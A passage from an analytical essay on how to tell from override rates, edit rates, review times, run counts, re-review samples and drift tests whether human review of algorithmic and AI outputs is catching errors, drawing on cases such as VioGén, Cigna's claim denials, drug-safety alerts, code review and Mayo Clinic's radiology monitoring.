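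The figures also leave out women who were harmed and did not go back to the police, so the true rates are higher. They are not broken down by what the officer did, either. To estimate the catch rate, the ministry would need to know how many of the women who turned out to be in danger had started with a low automatic rating, and how many of those an officer had moved up. Even that calculation would miss some catches, because if an officer raises a woman's level and the patrols keep her safe, the data will show her as never having been in danger.

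Evaluators can check whether the formula ranks women in roughly the right order without asking whether each rating was right. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen woman who was attacked again had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who wasn't. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by the psychologist in charge of VioGén and his team found values between 0.658 and 0.8. At those values, the formula ranks women better than chance but still puts many pairs in the wrong order. Eticas objects that most research on VioGén comes from people who helped develop it, and says the ministry never accepted its offer of a free internal audit.

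Deaths are the most widely reported outcome and the easiest to misread. The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after being scored by VioGén, and found that 55 (56%) had negligible or low ratings. About 83% of the women in active cases had ratings that low, so if ratings carried no information, about 83% of the women killed should have had them too. These shares imply that women with a medium or higher rating were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough, because the deaths are from reports released between 2010 and 2022 and the caseload is from 2024. The proportions had not changed much, though. *La lucha contra la violencia de género* (2013), an article in the Interior Ministry's journal, lists 12,758 of 15,756 cases (81%) as low risk. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues make the same point in a research poster, writing that most of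 the murdered women who had reported their partners were rated low because most women are, and that killings are proportionally more common at the higher levels.

The ministry objects to judging VioGén by these deaths because some came more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It also says that killings are very hard to predict, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who have reported violence since 2007 were later killed. It adds that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. That fall doesn't show how much the formula helped, let alone the officers' review, because Spain also introduced tracking devices and a telephone advice line in those years.

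The 55 deaths are still unacceptable, and more than half of the women in the reports had been placed in the groups that receive the least protection. The count is evidence about the formula and the protection attached to it. It provides very little evidence about whether police reviewed the ratings properly, because nobody has published how often they raised the level for women who would otherwise have been in the same position.

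### What later versions of VioGén changed

The 2014 study describes a system that Spain has since revised at least twice. In March 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which can raise a woman's level automatically. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of cases at extreme risk rose and the number at high risk almost doubled. The override rate should fall if the new calculation raises the ratings that officers used to raise by hand, even if officers are just as careful, but it could stay the same if they think the new ratings are still too low. An override rate from before 2019 is poor evidence of which happened.

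VioGén-2 replaced the earlier system in October 2024. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) then set out a new police protocol, which took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The main change to the scale, as the trade union CCOO summarises it, is the removal of the bottom level, "not appreciated" (the Times' "negligible"), which leaves low, medium, high and extreme. StopVAW's *Spain* (2025) adds that the revised version requires more detailed information from police.

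Removing a rating level changes the statistics even if nothing else changes. Eticas had found that 45% of cases received the bottom rating. An officer who would once have raised such a case to "low" now has no override to make, so the override rate falls. The outcome figures also change. If the old "negligible" and "low" groups, with repeat-harm rates of 8% and 14%, were about the same size and merged, the rate in the new "low" group would be about 11%. Someone comparing this with the old figure for "low" would see an improvement of three percentage points, even though no woman was safer.

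There is little early evidence about the new version. Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of VioGén-2's protocols because three of the last four women killed in the region had low ratings. But more than 80% of women have low ratings, so we would expect about three in four even if the ratings carried no information, and four deaths are too few to distinguish such a scale from one that works fairly well. This count is therefore not a strong reason for a review, though there may be good ones.

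### Employment offices in Poland and prisons in Catalonia

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, introduced in 2014, had an even lower override rate. A clerk asked each person who registered a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign one of three profiles, which limited the kinds of help the person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) cites government data showing that they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170.

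If even 5% of the profiles were wrong, the limit derived above means clerks corrected at most 12% of the wrong ones. A short questionnaire very likely misjudges at least one jobseeker in 20, so this figure is stronger evidence of weak review than Spain's 5%. But it doesn't measure how often clerks caught errors, because the override count doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. The count would also miss corrections by a clerk who disagreed with a profile and got a different one by entering an answer differently. Poland abandoned profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis.

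Unlike Poland's system, Catalonia's RisCanvi has a poorly documented override rate but unusually good evidence about its algorithm. The Catalan justice department has used it since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, escape, attack others or self-harm. Boards of prison professionals consult the ratings when they propose leave, open conditions or parole. According to press reports, staff change about 3% of the ratings. That figure deserves less weight than Poland's because it lacks a published count and period.

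An independent audit of RisCanvi by the company Dribia, published in 2024, compared the system's ratings with what prisoners later did. Martínez Cristóbal reports that the full assessment failed to flag 72% of those who went on to commit violent offences, and the shorter screening version missed 84%. For escapes, the full version missed 56% of cases and the screening version missed all of them. The auditors found that the administration had set the system mainly to avoid labelling harmless prisoners as dangerous, which makes misses more common.

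Together, the two figures show how little a 3% override rate could correct. If, for illustration, 10 in every 100 prisoners will commit a violent offence, the full assessment misses about 7 of them. Even if staff change 3 ratings in 100 and every change raises the rating of one of those 7, about 4 are still missed. In practice, more would be missed, because some changes would lower a rating or concern other prisoners.

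This doesn't show that the boards were careless. A miss in the audit is a prisoner who later offended, and the file may have contained no sign that they would. The first section defined a faulty output as one with an error that the reviewer *ought* to correct, and not every prediction that turns out wrong fits that definition. Having a second board rate the same prisoners without seeing the algorithm's answer would give a better idea of how many misses were avoidable.

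Martínez Cristóbal goes further and concludes that human oversight of both Spanish systems is ineffective in practice. He plausibly explains that officials who wrongly override the software take the blame alone, while those who follow its recommendation can blame the protocol. However, the main figure he offers for VioGén is the old 5%, which isn't enough to support that conclusion. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggests a more useful response to a low override rate. It proposes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated. The organisation would then have to show that the system and its oversight are good enough on that assumption, even if nobody had proved that reviewers were rubber-stamping.

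### An insurer's denials, at 1.2 seconds each

Time on review can occasionally show whether reviewers examined the cases, which an override rate can't. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of the American health insurer Cigna. The company's software, PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna considered the procedure justified. If it wasn't, company doctors signed off on the denial, often handling claims in large batches. Internal records showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

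At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time in total. As discussed in the first section, a log usually can't distinguish an expert who reads quickly from someone who only glances. But nobody can open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so this figure is about as good evidence as a review log can provide that the doctors did not examine individual cases.

It is much weaker evidence that the denials were wrong. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool rather than AI, meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The difference between refusing care and refusing payment may matter little to a patient who then has to pay the bill. If the list of diagnoses was accurate and the claims were coded correctly, a doctor who read every file would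 have denied most of the same claims. But if the list was too narrow, doctors signed off on the same mistake thousands of times.

Appeals could in principle show which of these is closer to the truth, but according to the investigation, Cigna estimated in a document that only 5% of people would appeal. Those who do are likely to have larger bills or stronger cases. A high success rate among appeals would therefore overstate the error rate among all denials, and the number of successful appeals would understate how many denials were wrong.

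Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue, without deciding how many of the denials were medically wrong. An error rate would not settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about whether a plan that promises a decision by a doctor keeps that promise when the doctor only signs the denial.

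### Drafted replies that doctors ignore and alerts that they dismiss

Reviewers in medicine often overrule software far more than officials do. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford who could start their replies to patients from an AI draft. On average, the clinicians used 20% of the drafts. In the scoping review cited in the previous section, clinicians in live pilots also used few drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

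If unused drafts count as rejections and edited drafts count as changes, the override rate in such pilots was close to 100%. This high rate isn't good evidence of careful review. A clinician may ignore a draft because it's wrong, because typing a short reply is quicker than reading the draft, or because the patient needs a phone call. When clinicians do use a draft, their edits are often about tone and length. The Stanford pilot measured how much clinicians used the drafts and how they felt about their work. They reported less exhaustion, although they didn't save time. Those measurements can show whether clinicians welcome the tool, but not what share of its errors they catch.

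The simulation by Biro and colleagues in the previous section could measure how often physicians caught errors, because the researchers knew which drafts contained them. The rate was only about one-third. The simulation and the live pilots differ in too many ways to combine their numbers. But physicians in the simulation edited many faulty drafts and left the error in, so an edit rate near 100% in a live pilot doesn't show that errors are being caught. The low rate of draft use in the pilots may protect patients more than the editing does, since an error in an unsent draft can't reach them.

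When a doctor prescribes a medicine electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or a dose too high for the patient's kidneys. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, reviewed the research and found override rates from 49% to 96%.

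A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which doctors who have seen too many irrelevant warnings begin to dismiss them without weighing their content. As with rubber-stamping, the reviewer's answer no longer depends on the case, except that here the reviewer rejects by default instead of approving. But doctors who read every warning and correctly judge most of them irrelevant would have the same override rate.

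In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) reported that doctors overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged 53% of them appropriate. Both rates varied widely between types of alert.

| Per 100 alerts | Allergy | Kidney-related dosing |
|---|---|---|
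| Overridden | 77 | 78 |
| Overridden appropriately | 71 | 9 |
| Overridden inappropriately | 6 | 69 |

A manager who saw only the first row would conclude that doctors treat the two kinds of warning alike. Doctors were mostly right to dismiss the allergy alerts, and the sensible fix is to remove outdated or trivial allergies from the records so that fewer alerts appear. They were mostly wrong to dismiss the alerts about kidney-related doses, so removing those because doctors "always override them" would take away a warning that was usually right. The researchers judged whether overrides were appropriate, not whether they harmed patients, and other experts might have drawn the line elsewhere. But no reasonable shift in that line would make the two columns look alike.

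### Twice as much code, with the same merge and revert rates

In software, the usual unit of review is the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague examines before merging it into the main version. Developers can later revert, or remove, a merged change that causes trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers and found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times the baseline, while the merge rate and the revert rate stayed flat.

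The optimistic interpretation is that AI doubled the developers' output without lowering its quality. The flat merge and revert rates are evidence against some bad outcomes. If the additional code had been so poor that reviewers rejected much more of it, the merge rate should have dropped. If it had been breaking products soon after release, and developers had responded as usual, the revert rate should have risen.

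But if volume doubles and the failure rate stays flat, the number of failures doubles too. For example, a company that has 1,000 pull requests a month, merges 80% of them and reverts 2% of those merged will have 16 reverts a month. At 2.09 times the volume and the same rates, it will have about 33. Users and on-call engineers are affected by the number of failures, not by failures as a share of pull requests.

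A flat merge rate has the same weakness as the edit rate discussed in the first section. It can stay flat while the AI error rate rises if reviewers also become less likely to object. Reviewers might object less because they have less time for each pull request. Unless they spend more hours on review in total, a 2.09-fold increase in pull requests leaves them 52% less time for each one. Smaller changes or more automated testing could make up for the lost time, but if reviewers read less closely instead, the merge rate would stay flat or rise.

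The revert rate might not reveal this. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, so a security hole or a miscalculation in a rarely used feature may remain for months. Many teams also fix a bad change with another change, which counts as an additional merged pull request and makes the team look more productive. And if people lack time to review, they may also lack time to investigate faults. The flat revert rate is reasonable evidence that obvious breakage per change did not increase rapidly. To find out whether reviewers were still catching errors, someone would have to re-examine a sample of merged changes from before and after, without knowing which period each came from.

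### Comparing the cases

| Case | Figure from the review process | Separate evidence of errors |
|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | Police change about 5% of ratings | Repeat harm and deaths by risk level, but not by what the officer did |
| Profiling, Poland | Clerks change 0.58% of profiles | None with the figure |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | Staff change about 3% of ratings, according to press reports | An audit of the ratings against later behaviour |
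| Cigna, United States | 1.2 seconds per denial | Appeals, which few patients make |
| Drafted patient replies | Clinicians use about 20% and edit nearly all of those | A separate simulation with known errors |
| Drug-safety alerts | Doctors override 53% in one large study, and 49–96% across earlier ones | Researchers' check of a sample of overrides |
| Pull requests | Merge and revert rates flat at 2.09 times the volume | Reverts, which depend on someone noticing the fault |

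The middle column can't be used to rank these processes. Doctors overrode kidney warnings about 15 times as often as Spanish police overrode VioGén's ratings, and the doctors were usually wrong. If VioGén seldom rates a woman too low, the police could be doing better than the doctors with an override rate of 5%. A target for the override rate, such as "at least 10%", wouldn't help either group, because the police could meet it by raising ratings at random and the doctors already exceed it.

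The kind of separate evidence matters as much as having some. The RisCanvi audit tested the algorithm, so it puts a limit on how much the staff can have corrected but doesn't show which of their changes were right. The outcome figures for VioGén mix the formula's mistakes with the officers' decisions and the effects of police protection. Only the study of drug alerts included a check of individual reviewer decisions, so only that study can show how much of the override rate was good judgement. The sample it checked contained only overrides, so it gives no information about the alerts that doctors accepted, some of which may have led them to change a correct prescription.

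## Which metric would show a decline first?

Auditors, researchers and journalists examined the processes in the previous section after the fact. To notice a decline while it is happening, a manager has to choose a metric to watch beforehand, and the best choice depends on what goes wrong. For example, a broken connection between two systems can stop some cases from reaching the AI without changing the edit rate.

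A manager can choose a metric by listing the ways the process could fail and noting, for each one, which logged figure would move first, in which direction, and which figures would not change. The unchanged figures deserve as much attention as the others, because people will still take them as evidence that the process is working.

| What fails | What moves first | Direction | What stays still |
|---|---|---|---|
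| The model or its settings get worse | Edit rate, if reviewers still check; score on a fixed set of test cases, if someone reruns it | Edits up, score down | Volume; often the model's name |
| The inputs shift | Mix of case types; share of cases the AI flags | Either | Often volume; edit rate, until outputs get worse |
| Routing breaks | Number of runs per AI system or case type | Down, often to zero | Edit rate of the cases that still arrive |
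| Volume outruns reviewers | Outputs per reviewer | Up | Approval rate; share of outputs later reversed |
| Reviewers stop checking | Time on review; edit rate | Down | Volume; test scores; complaints, for weeks |
| The AI gets worse while reviewers check less | Errors found in blind re-review | Up | Edit rate |

In a blind re-review, a second reviewer examines a sample of outputs without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. Most logs don't contain the results because producing them takes extra work.

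The edit rate appears in most rows, whether or not it changes. In the running example, reviewers edit 29.5 of 500 outputs in an average week, and chance moves that number by about 5 in either direction. If the AI error rate doubles to 10% and reviewers still catch 80% of errors, they will make 49 edits a week, which a manager would probably notice in the first week. If the AI error rate stays the same but reviewers catch only 40% of errors, edits fall to 19.5. That drop is also visible within a few weeks, but it looks like an improvement. If both happen together, the edit rate barely changes, as in the first section.

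Edit and override rates also change for reasons unrelated to quality. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, in discussing a faulty emergency-department alert, notes that override rates depend on the number of patients and how ill they are.

### When volume outruns the reviewers

At the software company from the previous section, where pull requests per developer doubled, He and colleagues also tracked code review. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half.

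If the 89% also applied in early 2025, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review at the end as at the beginning. AI reviewers looked at many of them, since AI review coverage rose from about 19% to 84%. It is unknown whether the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught.

The company could have calculated the load per reviewer as soon as volume began to rise, before anyone had skipped a review. This metric changes early because it measures a cause of missed errors. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code, reports that growing volume can lead to fatigue and then to shallow or skipped review. But a higher load can't show that errors are getting through, because a team with time to spare could absorb even a doubled load.

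Waiting time is harder to interpret. AI-written pull requests at the company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, as one would expect if the team were overloaded. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes automatically, and the delay shrank for many pull requests. A manager watching only that delay would have seen an improvement, even though it came from people no longer reviewing some of the changes.

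Average review rates can also hide lapses among particular contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and that rate barely changed as AI tools spread. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors accounted for it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. An organisation that tracks review coverage should therefore break it down by who submitted the work.

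### Run counts at Mayo Clinic

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few detailed accounts of monitoring in daily use. It describes 17 algorithms in the radiology department of Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. The clinic built the algorithms itself, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. They outline organs on scans, measure them or clean up images, and a person reviews the results. Systematic monitoring began in spring 2024. Before that, the team often learned of a fault when a radiologist reported a missing result, by which time the patient's report was already late.

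For two algorithms, the first sign of failure was a weekly run count of zero. The first, which maps nerve pathways in the brain, stopped running because someone had changed the series description, a text label that the scanner attaches to each set of images. The routing software uses this label to decide which algorithm to start. Staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team updated the routing rules. The second, which outlines the prostate for planning radiotherapy, stopped receiving images because of changes to the clinic's technical architecture. The team found that a different model was already available for the job and retired the old one.

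No measure of accuracy would have revealed either fault, because an algorithm that doesn't run makes no errors and produces nothing for reviewers to reject. The total number of runs would have been useless too, since the brain algorithm averages only 29 of roughly 10,400 runs a week and losing it lowers the total by 0.3%. The team noticed the faults because a weekly email listed each algorithm's count separately and each had its own control chart, a graph with limits that show when a value needs investigating.

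A week with no runs clearly signals a problem only if the algorithm normally runs often. If runs arrive independently at a steady rate, an algorithm that averages 29 runs a week will almost never have an empty week by chance. Three of Mayo's algorithms average three or four runs a week. At three a week, about one week in 20 would be empty with nothing wrong, so someone would need to wait for a second or third empty week before looking for a cause.

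Mayo also counts how often radiologists accept a result, send it for rework or reject it, which they can do for four algorithms in the clinic's own image viewer. One week, the count for an algorithm that measures body composition was far above its normal range. A single new user wanted the results of a different algorithm, which measures kidney stones, and had been responding to the body-composition results by mistake. The mistake mattered because these responses can allow a result into the patient's record, and the team revised its training materials, but it had nothing to do with the algorithm's quality. A sudden change in a review figure is worth breaking down by reviewer before investigating the AI.

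A third problem took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck had begun to crash. After each crash, a specialist had to draw the outline from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Specialists reported the crashes one by one, but each looked like a separate fault. The monthly failure rate rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% because it included earlier months with fewer failures. At the annual review, the team compared failed and successful scans and traced the crashes to very large images and thin slices, which mostly came from a new type of scanner.

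Cook and colleagues give good evidence that simple counts quickly reveal missing outputs, but they report much less about outputs that arrive with errors. The clinic relies mostly on reviewers to notice these errors and file tickets, which complacent reviewers don't do.

A broken rule can also stop some of a system's warnings while the rest continue. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine faults in hospital software that warns doctors about prescriptions, all related to how the software coded the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some faults triggered warnings by mistake, and others suppressed warnings that should have appeared. Doctors can't override a warning they never see, so the override rate doesn't reveal suppressed warnings. Counting warnings separately for each route would be more likely to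 reveal them.

### What radiologists say they monitor

Mayo's system is probably unusual. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring their AI systems, mainly because the projects were still in early testing. Practice may have changed since then, but the sample was probably ahead of the profession, because the researchers looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it. Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

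The most common method in the interviews was to compare the AI's results on old cases with the radiologists' reports. This takes a lot of time, and if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report, the two may agree because the radiologist deferred to the AI. Agreement would then rise as automation bias got worse. Blind re-review avoids this problem only if the second reader doesn't see the first reader's verdict and, ideally, doesn't see the AI's result either.

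Some departments give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the AI. One participant objected that "some will click, some won't click", and that people tend to click on errors rather than on normal results. Another said that clicking on every case adds to the workload the AI was supposed to reduce. The number of recorded disagreements therefore depends on radiologists' willingness to report them, and can fall because they lose interest. Automated and statistical methods were much rarer, and only one participant described using software to extract diagnoses from reports and compare them with the AI's output.

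### The three parts of detection delay

Detection delay is the time between the start of a decline and the alarm. It has three parts:

detection delay = wait until the signal exists + time to collect enough observations to tell it from noise + time until someone looks

Some metrics show a decline much sooner than others. An edit is logged immediately, but a cancer missed in breast screening may not become apparent for years. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an evaluation of Google's mammography AI, used 39 months of follow-up to judge the system on past scans. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing or late information about the right answer among the main challenges in monitoring medical AI.

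Even when a signal arrives at once, it may take weeks to stand out from ordinary variation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers. Some users complained of worse answers early that month, but staff could not distinguish their reports from the usual feedback, and the company's own tests did not detect the problem. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but nobody immediately connected them with such an ordinary change. Two other faults had also appeared in late August, so the complaints described a confusing variety of symptoms. The company deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after it began.

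Something similar happened in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to its coding product:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. It reversed this on 7 April, after 34 days.
- On 26 March, an update began discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The fix came on 10 April, after 15 days.
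- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to write less. The company removed it on 20 April, after 4 days.

Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the instruction to write less, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. A log that recorded only which model produced each output would have shown no change in any of these cases. A customer running a human-reviewed process on such a product should therefore also log changes to prompts, settings and software versions, although a supplier may not announce all of them. The dates of these changes won't trigger an alarm, but they can help reviewers find the cause faster after one goes off.

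An organisation has the most direct control over how long a warning goes unseen. Gaube and colleagues suggest reviewing aggregate figures weekly or monthly, with extra reviews after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or system updates. If a warning can appear at any time between reviews, it goes unseen for half a week on average under a weekly schedule and about two weeks under a monthly one. An automatic message when a figure crosses its limit removes most of this delay, provided a named person has to respond to it.

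### Three metrics on the same decline

The masked decline from the first section, in which released errors rise from 5 to 30 a week, is a useful test because the figure most organisations already have does not show it.

Suppose the organisation tracks edits, errors found on re-review, and complaints. Each week it draws 50 released outputs at random for blind re-review, and raises an alarm if the second reader finds three or more errors. The calculation assumes that this reader misses none. One escaped error in ten leads to a complaint, which arrives six weeks later, and three complaints in a week raise an alarm.

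| | Edit rate | Blind re-review of 50 | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average week before the decline | 29.5 edits | 0.5 errors | 0.5 complaints |
| Average week after its effect arrives | 29 edits | 3 errors | 3 complaints |
| Average time between false alarms | – | 72 weeks | 70 weeks |
| Average delay before a true alarm | No useful alarm | 1.7 weeks | 7.7 weeks |
| Errors released by then | – | About 50 | About 230 |

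Here the edit rate is both slow to show the decline and misleading. The weekly average falls by half an edit, while chance moves the weekly count by about five. Estimating the average precisely enough to detect that change would take more than 400 weeks of data, and a drop in edits looks reassuring.

The figures for re-review come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of finding a certain number of errors in a random sample. When 1% of released outputs contain an error, a weekly sample of 50 has three or more errors 1.4% of the time, or about once in 72 weeks. When 6% contain an error, the chance rises to 58%, so the alarm takes 1.7 weekly samples on average. In about one case in six, neither of the first two samples after the decline would trigger the alarm.

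Once complaints start arriving, they perform almost identically to the organisation's own re-review sample, because each count includes a tenth of the escaped errors. But complaints start six weeks later, and the process releases another 180 errors in that time. If a proper check takes three minutes, as in the earlier example, re-reviewing 50 outputs a week takes two and a half hours.

Both results depend on assumptions that could easily be too generous. If the second reader finds only half of the errors, the average delay rises from 1.7 to 5.3 weeks, which removes most of the advantage over complaints. Section two gave reasons to expect such misses, since the second reader is also looking for rare errors. Complaints depend on how many errors customers report. If one escaped error in 50 led to a complaint, the weekly average would rise only from 0.1 to 0.6, and an alarm set at three complaints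 a week would take most of a year to go off. A lower limit would help, but *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) is right that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

### Changes in the inputs and in the model's confidence

Re-review needs a person to judge each output. Software can measure input drift (a change over time in the kind of cases that arrive) as soon as cases come in, without anyone judging what is right or wrong. It can track the scores that many AI systems attach to their outputs just as quickly. Both are attractive as early signals, but they raise alarms about harmless changes and can miss harmful ones.

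*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested methods for detecting data drift on 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system. An AI model predicted which of 14 findings each X-ray contained. The researchers compared an earlier batch of X-rays with a later one, using a compressed description of each image, the model's 14 predictions, or both. They counted the inputs as having drifted if randomly shuffling X-rays between the batches would produce as large a difference less than 5% of the time.

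The arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020 was a natural test. The combined method detected the change, though with a delay, while the model's accuracy hardly moved. The alarm was therefore a correct warning that the data had changed but a false warning of model errors, at least on the measure available. That measure covered only the 14 findings, and another program had extracted the answers it treated as correct from radiologists' reports, so it could have missed some harm. Dolin and colleagues therefore argue for testing separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has got worse.

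The method is also harder to use in small processes. When the researchers added extra male patients to the later batch, the method needed 4,000 images per batch and 40% extra men to detect the change. With 500 images, it did not detect even the largest change they tried. A process with 500 outputs a week would need eight weeks to collect 4,000, by which time blind re-review would almost certainly have caught the decline in the example. Sensitivity also varied for reasons the researchers could not explain. The method detected 5% extra patients aged 18–35, but needed 30% extra patients over 65.

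A drift test with a 5% threshold will raise a false alarm in one comparison out of 20 when nothing has changed. An organisation that runs one such test a week can expect a false alarm about every 20 weeks. If it tests ten unrelated features of its inputs each week, it will have at least one false alarm in 40% of weeks. Combining the features into a single measure, as some of the systems surveyed in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* do, reduces the number of tests but makes it harder to tell what changed.

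Drift detection worked nearly as well with the model's predictions alone as with predictions and images combined. Organisations that have a score for each output but can't easily summarise their inputs may therefore still be able to detect drift. But the method only detects changes in the scores, and a model can make more mistakes while its scores look the same. Kore and colleagues note that image classifiers of this kind are often badly calibrated, meaning that more or fewer than 90% of the predictions given a 90% probability turn out to be right. Steady average confidence is therefore only weak evidence that the outputs are sound, though a fall is still a reason to look at them.

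Equipment can also shift scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of scans that the AI flagged by nearly a third. A clinic that bought a new machine could therefore see its flag rate jump with no change in its patients' health. The jump would still deserve attention because the threshold might need adjusting. The Google mammography system mentioned above ran on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. Evaluators found, without waiting years for cancers to appear, that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

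Drift measures are most useful for deciding when to check outputs more closely. If the mix of cases or the distribution of scores changes, the organisation can re-review 150 outputs that week instead of 50. Kore and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a drift alarm triggers the more laborious work of checking the model against right answers. They also point out that a sample with fixed quotas becomes outdated when the mix of cases changes. A team that always re-reviews 40 refund requests and 10 account problems will underestimate errors if account problems become common and the AI handles them badly.

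### Choosing one metric and its guards

The primary metric should be the fastest available figure that rises whenever more errors get out, whether the AI or the reviewers caused the increase. For most processes with a few hundred outputs a week, that is the number of errors found in a weekly blind re-review of released outputs. The other figures in the first table don't meet both conditions. Edits and time on review can stay flat or improve during a decline, reviewer load and input drift can rise without any additional errors, and complaints arrive late.

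Blind re-review can't sample an output that the process never produced, so the organization should also count weekly runs for each AI system and type of case, as at Mayo. Blind re-review is also poor at finding rare errors. If one released output in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a weekly sample of 50 will include one about every 20 weeks and will almost never include three in one week. Where such mistakes are possible, the organization should also track reports of serious harm and investigate every report instead of setting a weekly limit.

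Adding more alarms than this would produce more false alarms. Three independent metrics that each give a false alarm every 72 weeks will together give one about every 24 weeks, and people who have answered several false alarms will be slower to answer the next. The remaining figures are more useful for finding the cause after an alarm. If re-review finds more errors and the edit rate has risen, the AI has probably got worse while reviewers kept checking. If the edit rate has fallen, the reviewers are the likelier cause, and if it hasn't moved, both may have changed.

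Some organisations can reasonably choose a different primary metric. If an organisation regularly measures its reviewers' catch rate, for instance with seeded errors (known errors placed in the queue), and finds it steady, it can rely on the edit rate, which takes no extra work to collect and would reveal a doubling of AI errors within a week or so. The catch rate then becomes the most important guard, because the edit rate is informative only while the catch rate stays steady. Re-review is also less helpful where the second reader has no better way of recognising an error than the first, as with a prediction that someone will reoffend. In such cases the organisation has to use later outcomes as its primary metric and accept the delay, with run counts and the distribution of scores as guards in the meantime.

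## What does a figure of zero edits mean?

In an average week of the running example, reviewers change 29.5 of 500 outputs. If they change none one week, chance is not a serious explanation, because an unchanged process would produce such a week less than once in a trillion weeks. A sudden end to AI errors would not explain it either, because these reviewers also change 2% of sound outputs as a matter of taste. With a flawless AI system, they would still make about ten of these needless edits a week, and a week with none would occur about once in 24,000 weeks. The count can therefore reach zero only if reviewers stop making changes of taste as well as corrections.

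Zero edits can have at least six causes, and several can apply at once. For example, reviewers might stop reading because the drafts have become good.

| Explanation | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|
| The AI made no errors in this sample | A second reader checks the same outputs against the sources and finds nothing to correct |
| Reviewers did not look | They approved faster than anyone could read, or never opened the sources |
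| Reviewers looked but could not recognise the errors | They took their time and opened the sources, but a better-equipped reader finds errors in what they approved |
| Editing was harder than accepting | Edits return when changing a draft takes one click |
| Reviewers made corrections outside the log | The customer received a different version from the one the reviewer approved |
| Logging broke | A deliberate test edit does not appear in the log |

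### Finding the cause

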